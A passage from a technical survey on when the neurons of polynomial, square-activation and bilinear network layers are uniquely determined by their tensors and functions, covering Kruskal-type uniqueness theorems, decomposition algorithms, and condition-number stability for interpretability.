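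Polynomial networks often produce tensors with symmetries, which need their own uniqueness theorems. A layer of cubic neurons with a single output computes a sum of terms (aᵢ·x)³, which corresponds to the fully symmetric tensor Σ aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ. With 100 inputs, this polynomial has 171,700 coefficients and each term has 100 parameters, so the ratio is 1,717. *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank* (2015) proves that the decomposition is unique for almost all symmetric tensors with fewer terms than the ratio of coefficients to parameters per term, apart from a short list of exceptions. One exception is a sum of nine sixth powers in three variables, which has exactly two decompositions.

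A square-activation layer gives a partially symmetric tensor with terms aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗cᵢ. If the layer has n inputs and n outputs, counting parameters limits unique decompositions to about n²/4 terms, or 2,537 for n = 100. Domanov and De Lathauwer prove generic uniqueness for up to 185 terms at this size. A more general theorem by Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti, in *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties* (2023), raises the proven range to 2,337 terms. For n = 10, their bound gives only eight terms, fewer than the 14 that follow from Kruskal's theorem. *Non-defectivity of Segre-Veronese varieties* (2024) shows that symmetric formats are never defective if every vector appears at least three times in each term, but this result doesn't cover the layer here because aᵢ appears only twice and cᵢ once.

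These results compare a decomposition only with others of the same symmetric form. In 2014, Domanov and De Lathauwer did not know whether a tensor could have only one decomposition into terms of the form a⊗a⊗c but several into general terms of the form a⊗b⊗c.

### Certifying a particular tensor

The tensor a⊗a⊗a + b⊗b⊗a has only two terms, well within every generic bound, but its decomposition is not unique because both terms share the same third vector and the rotation problem returns. *Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2016) uses this example to criticise a test that declares a tensor identifiable whenever it has few enough terms. The test is right with probability one on tensors with random terms, but it uses no information about the tensor except its number of terms.

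A certificate, such as Kruskal's condition or the Lovitz–Petrov condition, instead checks the actual vectors. Chiantini and colleagues call a criterion effective if it succeeds for almost all tensors in the range where it applies. If an effective criterion fails on a trained network, the network's weights are among the exceptions, but the decomposition might still be unique.

The tangent-space test can also help certify that a particular tensor T has a unique decomposition. One computes the span of the tangent spaces at the given terms and checks by linear algebra that no term can move to nearby rank-one tensors whose tangent spaces remain in the span. One must also show that T is a smooth point of the set of r-term tensors, because the set may cross itself at T, and T could then have a second decomposition that the test would miss. Mathematicians know suitable equations for proving smoothness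 only when r is small. Chiantini and colleagues used this method to certify a 5×5×5 tensor with seven terms. At that size, Kruskal's theorem covers six terms, and generic uniqueness extends to nine.

### Finding the components

Even when a decomposition is unique, finding it may take too long. The general problem is NP-hard, so efficient methods need assumptions about the terms. *An Efficient Uniqueness Theorem for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition* (Koiran, 2024) gave the first efficient algorithm for generic third-order tensors with substantially more terms than dimensions, which works for up to 4n/3 terms.

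Koiran's algorithm restores the conditions for Jennrich's argument. With r > n terms, the factor matrices A and B are wider than they are tall, and the quotients T₁⁻¹Tₖ of the slices no longer share eigenvectors or commute. If we could add r−n rows to A and to B to make them square and invertible, the enlarged quotients would commute again. The algorithm finds larger commuting matrices that contain the known quotients in their upper left corners, then applies Jennrich's method to them. One of its conditions is that the column spaces of certain n×n matrices together span 3(r−n) dimensions. This number cannot exceed n, so r can be at most 4n/3.

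Koiran's algorithm needs only four slices. For an n×n×4 tensor, Kruskal's theorem guarantees uniqueness only up to n+1 terms, so Koiran's result is most useful for a layer with few outputs. For full n×n×n tensors, Sivan's later algorithm works for the whole Kruskal range.

Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024), in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, get close to 2n terms by arranging the slices in a large matrix. The smallest useful version takes three slices and forms

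M = (−T₂ −T₃ 0; T₁ 0 −T₃; 0 T₁ T₂).

For a single term a⊗b⊗c, the slices along the first mode are Tᵢ = aᵢbcᵀ, so each block of M is bcᵀ multiplied by the corresponding entry of (−a₂ −a₃ 0; a₁ 0 −a₃; 0 a₁ a₂). This 3×3 matrix has determinant zero and rank two, so each term adds at most 2 to the rank of M. Since M has 3n rows, its rank can be used to count up to 3n/2 terms, whereas the rank of a single slice can count at most n.

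Larger versions use q slices. The row blocks of M correspond to sets of p slices and the column blocks to sets of p+1. If a column's set is the row's set plus slice i, the block is Tᵢ or −Tᵢ; otherwise it is zero. With q = 2p+1, the ratio between the number of rows and the rank of one term is (2p+1)n/(p+1), which approaches 2n as p grows. The algorithm then recovers the terms as follows:

1. Build M and compute its column space.
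2. Choose one column block and keep only the vectors in the column space that are zero outside its p+1 nonzero row blocks. After some sign changes, these vectors form the space spanned by the matrices dᵢbᵢᵀ, where dᵢ holds the first p+1 entries of aᵢ.
3. Find the rank-one matrices in this space with an existing algorithm. They give every bᵢ and dᵢ up to scale.
4. Exchange the second and third modes and repeat. This gives every cᵢ together with some entries of aᵢ, and comparing those entries shows which c belongs to which b.
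5. Insert the known b's and c's into T = Σ wᵢ⊗bᵢ⊗cᵢ and solve for the w's, which is a linear problem.

Three slices are not enough for the third step when r > n, because a general r-dimensional space of 2×n matrices then contains too many rank-one matrices. Kothari and colleagues guarantee success with 18 or more slices. They also list eleven efficiently checkable conditions on the terms that together certify uniqueness.

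The limit of 2n applies only to very large tensors. The proved bound for decomposition subtracts q³/4, which is at least 1,458, so it gives no guarantee for n = 100. It exceeds Koiran's 4n/3 only when n is above about 6,600. Determining the rank alone is easier. For n = 100 and q = 20, the theorem covers up to 160 terms, but M then has more than 18 million rows.

Other matrices built in a similar way are unlikely to close the gap to n²/3. Kothari and colleagues prove that if the entries of M are linear in the tensor's entries and every term adds the same amount to M's rank, the method cannot handle more than 6n + 2 terms. Making the entries polynomials of a fixed higher degree still gives only a constant multiple of n. If the vectors are random, efficient algorithms can handle about n^(3/2) terms, or roughly 1,000 for n = 100, but they rely on the vectors being nearly orthogonal, which trained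 weights need not be. For the layer with 1,024 neurons, the generic theorems cover more than 21,000 terms, while the method of Kothari and colleagues cannot exceed 512.

Decomposing a tensor into more components than dimensions is easier when the tensor has more modes. If we merge the modes of an n×n×n×n tensor in pairs, it becomes an n²×n² matrix, and each term becomes a rank-one matrix built from the vectors aᵢ⊗bᵢ and cᵢ⊗dᵢ. These vectors have n² entries, so up to n² of them can be linearly independent, even though the original vectors have only n entries. Algorithms that use this fact can decompose almost all such tensors with up to a constant multiple of n² terms. With five modes, we can merge two pairs and apply Kruskal's theorem to guarantee uniqueness for slightly more than n² terms, or about 10,000 for n = 100.

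Koiran and Kothari et al. assume exact input and mostly treat eigenvalue computations as exact. They leave open how errors in the tensor would affect the components their algorithms find.

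## How stable the components are when the tensor changes slightly

A uniqueness theorem applies to decompositions that add up to exactly the same tensor. But trained weights only approximate any simple structure a task has, and a second training run gives a slightly different function. Components are useful as features only if a small change in the tensor changes them only slightly, and uniqueness does not guarantee this.

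For example, take a square-activation layer with two neurons that read x₁ and x₂ separately. Its outputs are x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + (1+ε)x₂². The two slices of its tensor are the identity and the diagonal matrix (1 0; 0 1+ε), so Jennrich's argument recovers the neurons as the eigenvectors of the second slice. They are unique whenever ε is not zero. Now suppose that retraining adds a small term 2δx₁x₂ to the second output. The second slice becomes

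(1 δ; δ 1+ε),

and its eigenvectors turn by ½·arctan(2δ/ε).

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the neurons' directions turn by about 0.6°, and the neurons still read almost exactly x₁ and x₂. With ε = 0.01 and the same δ, the directions turn by about 32°. The neurons then read 0.85x₁ − 0.53x₂ and 0.53x₁ + 0.85x₂, even though no output changes by more than 0.01 on inputs of length 1. The decomposition is unique in both cases, but interpreting the neurons' directions would be safe only for ε = 1.

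### The condition number

The condition number κ of a CP decomposition is the largest factor by which a very small change in the tensor can be magnified in its rank-one terms. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2016), in *The condition number of join decompositions*, proved that

κ = 1/σ_min(U), where U = [U₁ U₂ … Uᵣ].

Each block Uᵢ describes how one term can move while staying rank-one. A term a⊗b⊗c, with a, b and c scaled to length 1, can grow or shrink, or one of its vectors can turn. The directions of these movements form the term's tangent space, which has n₁+n₂+n₃−2 dimensions. An orthonormal basis consists of a⊗b⊗c and all tensors q⊗b⊗c, a⊗q⊗c and a⊗b⊗q, where q runs through an orthonormal basis of the space perpendicular to the vector it replaces. Writing each basis tensor as one long column gives Uᵢ.

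The matrix U places these blocks side by side. Multiplying U by a vector of coefficients adds the movements of all the terms, giving the change in the tensor. Because each basis is orthonormal, the length of the coefficient vector equals the combined size of the movements. The smallest singular value σ_min(U) is therefore the smallest change in the tensor that movements of combined size 1 can produce. If σ_min(U) is 0.01, the terms can move by a combined 1 while the tensor changes by only 0.01, so κ is 100.

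In the two-neuron example, nearly all the columns of U are perpendicular. The exceptions are pairs of columns for movements that have almost the same effect on the tensor. For example, turning the first vector of term 1 towards x₂ adds e₂⊗e₁⊗c₁, and turning the second vector of term 2 towards x₁ adds e₂⊗e₁⊗c₂. If θ is the angle between the output weights c₁ = (1, 1) and c₂ = (1, 1+ε), these two columns have inner product cos θ, and κ is 1/√(1 − cos θ). Reducing ε from 1 to 0.01 shrinks the angle from 18° to 0.3° and raises κ from 4.4 to 284.

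For small changes, the terms move by at most about κ times the change in the tensor. Adding 2δx₁x₂ changes the tensor by 0.014, measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries. When κ is 284, the estimated maximum movement is about 4, twice the size of the whole tensor. The terms actually move by about 1.5, because the estimate is accurate only for much smaller changes.

κ is at least 1, and it equals 1 if every two terms have perpendicular vectors in at least three modes. It is infinite if the terms can vary continuously without changing their sum, as five terms in a 4×4×3 tensor can. It also grows without limit when sums of r terms approach a tensor of higher rank, as in the border-rank example.

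Rescaling individual terms does not change κ, so κ does not measure their relative sizes. An error of 0.1 that hardly matters for a term of size 10 can completely obscure a term of size 0.1.

A finite κ does not prove uniqueness either, because κ depends only on nearby decompositions. A general 4×4×4 tensor of rank six has a finite κ but two decompositions.

*A condition number for the tensor rank decomposition* (Vannieuwenhoven, 2016) illustrates the practical danger of unstable terms with an example from chemistry. Chemists shine light of different wavelengths on several mixtures of fluorescent molecules and record the light that comes back. The measurements form a tensor with approximately one rank-one term per type of molecule. Vannieuwenhoven objects that analysts too often interpret the terms as soon as they fit the data closely. A close fit implies accurate terms only if the condition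 number κ is small.

### Typical values

The average condition number depends on what is drawn at random. In *The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite*, Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2019) drew the tensor itself from a Gaussian density restricted to tensors of rank at most r. For rank two, they proved that the average is infinite in every format where almost all such tensors have a unique decomposition. For higher ranks, they also assumed that every dimension is at least 3 and that almost all tensors of rank r−2 have a unique decomposition when every dimension is reduced by two. For large tensors, these assumptions hold for nearly all ranks up to the limit given by counting parameters.

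The average of κ can be infinite even if a typical tensor has stable components, because the proof uses a small subset of tensors on which κ is so large that the average diverges. If we consider only the directions of the terms and ignore their sizes, the average is finite for rank two, and experiments suggest that it is finite for higher ranks too. This is encouraging for interpretability, which mostly concerns directions, although the two-neuron example shows that directions can also be unstable.

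When the vectors in each term are drawn at random instead, the average condition number κ can be infinite. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2018), in *On the average condition number of tensor rank decompositions*, proved this for n₁×n₂×2 tensors, but found strong evidence that the average is finite when all three dimensions are at least 3. For seven random terms in a 7×7×2 tensor, κ exceeded 10,000 with 10% probability.

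The stability of a bilinear layer's decomposition depends on the number of outputs, which is the number of slices in the layer's tensor. *Pencil-based algorithms for tensor rank decomposition are not stable* (Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven, 2018) proves a lower bound on the condition number κ that holds for any input weights if the output weights are random. With two outputs and a large number r of neurons, κ exceeds 4r² with a probability of at least about 5%. For 100 neurons, 4r² is 40,000. With two outputs, each neuron's output weights form a vector in a plane, and among many such vectors some are nearly parallel. Vectors have more room to spread out in higher dimensions, so with m outputs the bound grows as r^(2/(m−1)). For ten outputs and 100 neurons, this factor is less than 3.

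A newly initialised layer resembles the model with random vectors, but training changes the weights in ways that neither model describes. These averages therefore cannot replace a calculation for the trained network.

### Compression and reduction to two slices

Computing κ directly is slow for large tensors. If the vectors in a mode span only a small subspace, a Tucker decomposition can express the tensor in an orthonormal basis of that subspace, leaving a smaller core tensor to decompose. *The condition number of many tensor decompositions is invariant under Tucker compression* (Dewaele, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven, 2021) proves that κ is exactly the same for the core as for the original tensor, even though fewer perturbations fit inside the smaller space. For a 265×371×7 tensor of rank three from food science, computing κ from the 3×3×3 core took 6.9 milliseconds instead of 110 seconds.

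Compression doesn't help if the neurons already span all the dimensions. For a bilinear layer with 256 inputs, 256 outputs and 1,024 neurons, U would have almost 17 million rows and 784,000 columns.

Retraining a network of cubic neurons with one output always gives another fully symmetric tensor. Restricting perturbations to symmetric tensors could reduce the condition number but can't increase it. In *Three decompositions of symmetric tensors have similar condition numbers*, Dewaele, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2021) conjecture that this restriction doesn't change the condition number for tensors with three or more modes, and prove this for decompositions with up to two terms.

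Reducing a tensor to two slices, as Jennrich's algorithm does, can make its components much less stable. Adding a third output, x₁² − x₂², to the two-neuron layer with ε = 0.01 changes the output weights to (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1.01, −1). These point in very different directions, so κ falls from 284 to 1.2. An algorithm that uses only the first two slices still solves the problem with κ = 284.

Random combinations of slices can fail in the same way. The 2018 paper by Beltrán and colleagues covers every algorithm that reduces the third mode to two dimensions with a projection chosen independently of the tensor. If n₁ ≥ n₂ ≥ n₃ > r+1, each such algorithm is numerically unstable on an open set of rank-r tensors. Since the set is open, the algorithm stays unstable after any sufficiently small change to one of these tensors that preserves its rank.

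To test this, they built 89×29×11 tensors with ten almost perpendicular terms, for which κ is about 1. A standard optimisation method recovered the terms with an error of about 4×10⁻¹⁶, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The two-slice method's error grew as the tensors approached one chosen to be difficult for it, in inverse proportion to the distance. On random tensors, the two-slice methods typically lost a few digits of precision. The authors recommend refining the result with an optimisation method that uses the whole tensor. This works well against rounding errors, but they were unsure whether a two-slice result is a better starting point than a random one when the tensor contains substantial noise.

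### A robust form of Kruskal's theorem

The condition number describes very small changes and nearby decompositions. *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) proves a version of Kruskal's theorem that allows errors of finite size and also rules out distant decompositions.

The robust Kruskal rank replaces the ordinary Kruskal rank and depends on a tolerance τ. It is the largest k such that every set of k columns forms a matrix whose smallest singular value is at least 1/τ. For two unit vectors a millionth of a degree apart, it is 2 only if τ is at least about 81 million.

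Suppose that the three factor matrices have columns of bounded length and robust Kruskal ranks that add up to at least 2r + 2. Then any other decomposition with at most r terms and bounded columns that gives nearly the same tensor must have nearly the same factors, up to order and scaling. The theorem guarantees that the factors agree to within a given error if the two tensors agree to within that error divided by a polynomial in r, the dimensions, τ and the bounds on length. Bounding the columns of the second decomposition excludes huge terms that almost cancel, and the theorem requires nothing else of those columns.

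The hard part of the proof was keeping errors from accumulating. A direct approximate version of Kruskal's permutation lemma multiplies the error by about τn each time it moves to a smaller subspace, so with k steps the initial error would have to be smaller than 1/(τn)ᵏ. Bhaskara and colleagues found a different induction that avoids this error growth.

The polynomial in the theorem can still be very large, because it includes a factor of r⁶, which is about 3×10¹⁵ for the 383 terms that Kruskal's theorem allows in a 256×256×256 tensor. This bound guarantees the factors to within 0.1 only if the tensors agree to about 16 decimal places. The components may be far more stable than this worst-case guarantee suggests, but the bound can't establish that for a trained layer of this size.

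### Comparing two training runs

Suppose two runs produce square-activation layers with the same number of neurons, and their tensors differ by a small amount Δ. If κΔ is much smaller than the individual terms, the second tensor has a decomposition close to the first run's neurons. If the second tensor's decomposition is also unique, it must consist of the second run's neurons, so the neurons in the two runs approximately match, up to order and scaling.

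If κΔ is large, the neurons can differ greatly even though the functions are almost the same. In the example with ε = 0.01, someone comparing neurons one by one might conclude that the two runs had learned different features. It would be better to compare the two neurons as a group, because they span the same plane in both runs and their combined contribution changes by only 0.014. The compression theorem of Dewaele and colleagues also covers decompositions into larger blocks, so one can calculate how stable such groups are.

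The same caution applies to the eigenvectors of an interaction matrix, which Pearce and colleagues compared across training runs. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a very small change in the matrix can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle.

Two runs can agree on all the available data while their tensors differ in directions that the data rarely reach, so similar accuracy on a dataset does not make Δ small. The black-diamond classifier of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues is an example. We therefore need to calculate Δ from the weights and compare κΔ with the size of each term before deciding whether a difference between neurons is meaningful.

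### Measurements on trained networks

No one appears to have published the condition number of a CP decomposition of trained network weights. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) reports condition numbers between 6 and 12 during the training of a three-layer linear network, but they are for the Gauss-Newton matrix, which approximates the curvature of the loss.

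The closest evidence comes from attempts to compress image classifiers. *Stable Low-rank Tensor Decomposition for Compression of Convolutional Neural Network* (Phan, Sobolev and colleagues, 2020) approximated trained convolutional layers with CP decompositions. In most cases, standard algorithms produced very large terms that nearly cancelled each other. In a 500-term approximation of one of the last layers of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, the largest term was more than 30 times the size of the smallest.

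They also measured sensitivity, the average change in the tensor caused by adding a little random noise to the factors. This is the reverse of κ, which measures how much the terms change when the tensor does. Sensitivity increased with the number of terms. Phan and colleagues reduced it by searching for less sensitive factors while keeping the fitting error within a fixed bound. Quite different terms can meet the same bound, so a good fit alone does not determine the components.

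These results concern approximations that an algorithm fitted to the weights afterwards. The neurons in a square-activation layer already provide an exact decomposition, so calculating κ requires no fitting. For 20 inputs, 10 outputs and 30 neurons, U has 4,000 rows and 1,440 columns, small enough for a laptop to compute its singular values in seconds.

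## What the function of a bilinear layer determines about its neurons

Kruskal's theorem, applied to the factors D, W and V of a bilinear layer, can show that no other neurons give the same tensor T. But the layer's function determines only the symmetrised tensor, because both input modes of T always receive the same vector x. Neurons with a different T might still compute the same outputs.

The interaction matrix Q for an output is the symmetric part of its slice S, and the rest of the slice is the antisymmetric matrix A = ½(S − Sᵀ). The number xᵀAx equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx. Since Aᵀ = −A, it also equals −xᵀAx, so it must be zero. As Pearce and colleagues point out, the antisymmetric part therefore never contributes to the output. The function f(x) = xᵀQx does determine the symmetric part completely, because

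xᵀQy = ½[f(x+y) − f(x) − f(y)].

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the general form of this identity, called polarisation, to match polynomials of any degree with symmetric tensors.

Swapping w and v within one neuron changes T but not its symmetrised version, so a layer with r neurons can have up to 2ʳ different tensors for one function. These swaps are harmless, since the neurons still read the same directions. But the function can also leave the directions themselves open. The two-input layer introduced at the start has neurons (x₁+x₂)(x₁−x₂) and x₁x₂, and outputs x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − x₂² and 2x₁x₂. Its three factor matrices all have Kruskal rank 2, so Kruskal's theorem applies and T has no other decomposition into two terms. Yet the first output is itself a product:

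x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − x₂² = (x₁ + (2+√5)x₂)(x₁ + (2−√5)x₂).

A different layer could compute (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂² in one neuron and x₁x₂ in the other, and send each to its own output. The polynomial x₁² − x₂² + t·x₁x₂ splits into two real factors for every real t, so there are infinitely many choices for the first neuron.

### Square-activation layers

If W and V are equal, T is already symmetric and the difficulty disappears. Usevich and colleagues show that the neurons of a square-activation layer are unique exactly when the tensor has only one decomposition into terms of the form a⊗a⊗c, where a holds a neuron's input weights and c its output weights. Let k_W and k_D be the Kruskal ranks of the input and output weights. With r neurons, their sufficient condition is

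2 ≥ (2r − k_D)/(k_W − 1),

where k_W must be at least 2 and k_D at least 1. This rearranges to 2k_W + k_D ≥ 2r + 2, which is Kruskal's condition with the input weights counted twice.

Random weights have the largest Kruskal ranks that their dimensions allow. With d inputs, d outputs and at least d neurons, both ranks are d, and the condition becomes r ≤ 1.5d − 1. For d = 512, this allows up to 767 neurons. An ordinary layer commonly has a hidden width of 4d, or 2,048. A bilinear layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so it has the same number of parameters at a width of 8d/3, or about 1,365, which is still far above the limit.

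Usevich and colleagues say that their condition is not the best possible, but standard polynomial-time algorithms can recover the weights whenever it holds. For almost all weights, the 2014 bounds of Domanov and De Lathauwer raise the limit at d = 512 to 991 neurons, and the theorem of Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti raises it to 64,704.

No uniqueness theorem can cover more than d(d+1)/2 neurons, however many outputs the layer has. The squares (aᵢ·x)² are quadratic forms in d variables, a space of dimension d(d+1)/2, so any larger set of them is linearly dependent. As in any CP decomposition, the output vectors can then change without changing the tensor. For d = 512, the limit is 131,328 neurons.

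All these results compare a layer only with layers that have the same number of neurons or fewer. One extra neuron destroys uniqueness, since it can have zero output weights and any input weights. So if training produces a layer with 2,048 neurons whose function needs only 2,047, infinitely many sets of 2,048 neurons compute that function.

### A bilinear neuron as two squares

Any bilinear neuron can be rewritten with squares:

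(w·x)(v·x) = ¼[(w+v)·x]² − ¼[(w−v)·x]².

A bilinear layer with r neurons is therefore a square-activation layer with 2r neurons, but the same theorems do not cover it. The two squares from one neuron have output vectors c/4 and −c/4, which are parallel, so k_D is 1. The condition of Usevich and colleagues then requires k_W to be at least 2r + ½, which no bilinear layer satisfies because the Kruskal rank of 2r vectors is at most 2r. The generic theorems for square activations do not help either, because they allow exceptions of probability zero, and output vectors drawn at random come in parallel pairs with probability zero.

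The squares really are ambiguous. Write p and q for the numbers ½(w+v)·x and ½(w−v)·x, so that the neuron computes p² − q². For every real t,

p² − q² = (p cosh t + q sinh t)² − (p sinh t + q cosh t)².

This is a hyperbolic rotation. It mixes p and q much as an ordinary rotation would, but it preserves the difference of their squares instead of the sum. For example,

x₁² − x₂² = (1.25x₁ + 0.75x₂)² − (0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂)².

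Someone who took the squares as features would have no reason to prefer x₁ and x₂ to the second pair.

The original factors do not have this problem. Before squaring, the two new quantities add to eᵗ(p+q) and subtract to e⁻ᵗ(p−q). Since p+q is w·x and p−q is v·x, the hyperbolic rotation only lengthens one factor and shortens the other. In the example, the sum and difference are 2(x₁+x₂) and ½(x₁−x₂), so the factors still point along x₁+x₂ and x₁−x₂.

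A single product (w·x)(v·x) determines the directions of w and v up to order, because it is zero exactly where w·x = 0 or v·x = 0, and any other pair of linear factors with the same product must vanish on the same two hyperplanes. For a whole layer, the remaining question is when the function determines the separate products.

### Uniqueness of block terms

After symmetrisation, a neuron contributes c⊗Q, where Q = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ). Q has rank two unless w and v are parallel, in which case c⊗Q is rank-one, so CP theory does not fit bilinear neurons in general. *Decompositions of a Higher-Order Tensor in Block Terms* (De Lathauwer, 2008) develops the theory of block-term decompositions, one of which writes a tensor as a sum of terms, each the outer product of a vector and a matrix of rank at most L. Bilinear neurons fit this form with L = 2. If the decomposition is unique, the function determines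 every term cᵢ⊗Qᵢ, and factorising Qᵢ gives the directions of wᵢ and vᵢ.

Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, restate De Lathauwer's main conditions. The simplest requires that no two output vectors are parallel and that the 2r vectors w₁, v₁, …, wᵣ, vᵣ are all linearly independent. The proof extends Jennrich's argument. Let M be the matrix with these 2r vectors as columns, and suppose for simplicity that it is square. Two weighted sums of the slices, S₁ and S₂, then satisfy

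S₁S₂⁻¹ = M · diag(μ₁, μ₁, μ₂, μ₂, …, μᵣ, μᵣ) · M⁻¹.

Each eigenvalue appears twice, and its eigenspace is the plane that wᵢ and vᵢ span. Once we know the planes, we can separate the terms. The method needs only two outputs, but it can handle at most d/2 neurons, or 256 for d = 512.

De Lathauwer's other condition resembles Kruskal's. Let k′ be the largest number such that, for every choice of k′ neurons, their w's and v's are linearly independent all together. If

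k_D + 2k′ ≥ 2r + 2,

the output vectors are unique. If they are also linearly independent, so is the whole decomposition. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and random weights, k′ is 256 and the condition holds for up to 510 neurons. Both conditions rule out competing terms with any matrices of rank at most two, symmetric or not, so they cover the symmetric matrices of a bilinear layer.

In a layer with two neurons and two outputs, whether the neurons are unique depends on the number of inputs. With four inputs, random weights meet the first condition and the neurons are unique. With three inputs, suppose the neurons compute (x₁+x₃)(x₁−x₃) and (x₂+x₃)(x₂−x₃). Their difference is x₁² − x₂², which is also a product, (x₁+x₂)(x₁−x₂). Any two of these three products can generate the same outputs, so three different sets of neurons compute the function. The same happens for almost all weights in a layer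 of this size, because two such products are both zero on four lines through the origin, and there are three ways to cover four lines with a pair of planes. With two inputs there can be infinitely many sets, as the opening example showed. A square-activation layer with two neurons and two outputs needs only two inputs for its neurons to be unique.

When the output vectors are linearly independent, De Lathauwer also shows that the block terms are unique if and only if no combination of the matrices Qᵢ has rank two or less, apart from multiples of the Qᵢ themselves. *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (2013) gives a new proof of this result. The three-input layer fails the test because Q₁ − Q₂ has rank two. For networks with real weights, the test is slightly too strict, because a combination such as x₁² + x₂² has rank two but no real linear factors, so no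 bilinear neuron could compute it.

Domanov and De Lathauwer prove generic uniqueness for larger numbers of block terms. If the layer has at least as many outputs as neurons, their bound for L = 2 is (d−2)² terms. But they draw the row space and column space of each matrix independently, whereas in a bilinear layer the two spaces are the same plane. Symmetric matrices have measure zero among the matrices they consider, so their bound does not automatically apply to bilinear layers.

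### Layers with more neurons than inputs

A layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 neurons is far outside the range that De Lathauwer's conditions cover. Each neuron has 1,536 weights, but rescaling makes two of them redundant, so the layer has 2,048 × 1,534 or about 3.1 million free parameters. The symmetrised tensor has 512 × 131,328 or about 67 million independent entries.

As with CP decompositions, the neurons may not be unique even when they have no more free parameters than the tensor has entries. In the three-input example, both counts are 12, but three different sets of neurons give the same function. With 512 inputs and one output, two neurons have 2,046 free parameters and the tensor has 131,328 entries, yet infinitely many pairs give the same function.

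A theorem of Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti can turn the count into a proof, although they do not discuss bilinear layers. Suppose that the allowed terms form a single family of dimension N, that changes of basis map this family to itself, and that the surrounding space, of dimension M, has no smaller nonzero subspace that changes of basis also map to itself. Then sums of up to M/N − N terms are never defective. By the result of Massarenti and Mella, almost all sums with one term fewer have a unique decomposition, provided that only finitely many terms share a typical term's tangent space.

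Bilinear neurons meet this last requirement if there are at least two outputs. Changing a neuron's output vector c while keeping its product gives tangent directions c′⊗Q for every vector c′. Changing w or v gives only tangent directions with output vector c. The tangent space therefore contains many tensors with output vector c, but only multiples of c′⊗Q for any other output vector c′. We can read c and Q from the tangent space and recover the neuron.

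For 512 inputs and 512 outputs, N is 1,534 and M/N − N is about 42,299, so almost all bilinear layers with up to 42,298 neurons have unique neurons. A layer with 2,048 neurons is well within this range.

This result is generic, so it does not certify a particular trained layer. *Computing linear sections of varieties* (2022) gives an algorithm that both finds and certifies decompositions whose terms must come from a chosen algebraic family, such as low-rank matrices multiplied by vectors. The algorithm succeeds on almost all tensors with few enough terms. For a layer with 510 neurons or fewer, one can also check De Lathauwer's conditions directly.

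### The number of outputs

A layer with one output computes xᵀQx for a single matrix Q, and with two or more neurons it runs into the rotation problem again. For any t,

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = x₁(x₂ + t·x₃) + x₃(x₄ − t·x₁).

The neurons on the right have different input directions for each t, but the output stays the same. If the w's and v's of r neurons are all linearly independent, the sets of neurons that compute the same output form a family with 2r(r−1) dimensions, not counting rescalings. For 256 neurons, that is 130,560 dimensions.

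The one-output case is different because c is then a number, so a neuron's tangent space depends only on the plane that w and v span. The function of a square-activation layer with two or more neurons and one output also doesn't determine its neurons. Usevich and colleagues require an activation of degree at least three in that case, because a cubic neuron supplies the third tensor mode by itself.

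A second output supplies another slice, and the terms of both slices must use the same w's and v's. For 512 inputs, counting parameters gives these limits on the number of neurons:

| Outputs | Square-activation layer | Bilinear layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 256 |
| 10 | 2,520 | 1,272 |
| 512 | 65,728 | 43,833 |

With two outputs, random weights reach both limits, by Jennrich's theorem for squares and by De Lathauwer's first condition for bilinear neurons. The row for ten outputs is relevant to handwritten-digit classifiers such as those of Pearce and colleagues, whose interaction matrices have 512 eigenvalues. The function of such a layer would not determine a unique set of neurons if the layer had more than 1,272 of them. A layer with 2,048 neurons needs at least 17 outputs for uniqueness to be possible, and with 25 or more, the theorem of Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti guarantees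 uniqueness for almost all weights.

Only linearly independent outputs count towards these totals, so a trained output map D of low rank can make the neurons ambiguous even if the layer has hundreds of outputs. Studying one output direction at a time, as Pearce and colleagues do with eigenvectors, also discards the relations between slices that would identify the neurons.

### What a gate changes

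Many language models use gated layers, whose neurons compute σ(w·x)(v·x) with a nonlinear function σ on one factor. In *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, Breslow (2026) works out whether w and v can still be swapped. With a = w·x and b = v·x, swapping them leaves the neuron unchanged only if σ(a)b = σ(b)a for all a and b. This requires σ(a)/a to be constant, so σ must in effect be linear. With a nonlinear gate, the two factors are therefore not interchangeable.

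The gate also restricts rescaling. Multiplying w by a positive number and dividing v by it still preserves the output if σ is ReLU, but generally not if σ is SiLU or GELU. Every gate still allows multiplying v by any nonzero number and dividing the neuron's output weights by the same number, a rescaling noted in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026).

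These results list changes that preserve the function, but neither work proves that no others exist. The tensor theorems cannot prove this either, because a layer gated with ReLU, SiLU or GELU does not compute a polynomial. Removing the activation function makes w and v interchangeable, but it also lets us represent the function as a tensor and study its decompositions.

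## Identifiability of deep polynomial networks

The theorems on CP decompositions apply directly to a single square-activation layer. In a stack of layers, the second layer squares combinations of the first layer's squares, so the first layer's neurons are no longer separate terms in a sum. Proving that the function determines the weights requires other methods, and many of the results show only that the number of solutions is finite.

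Most of the theory concerns networks that alternate weight matrices with powers:

f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} σ(… σ(W₁x))).

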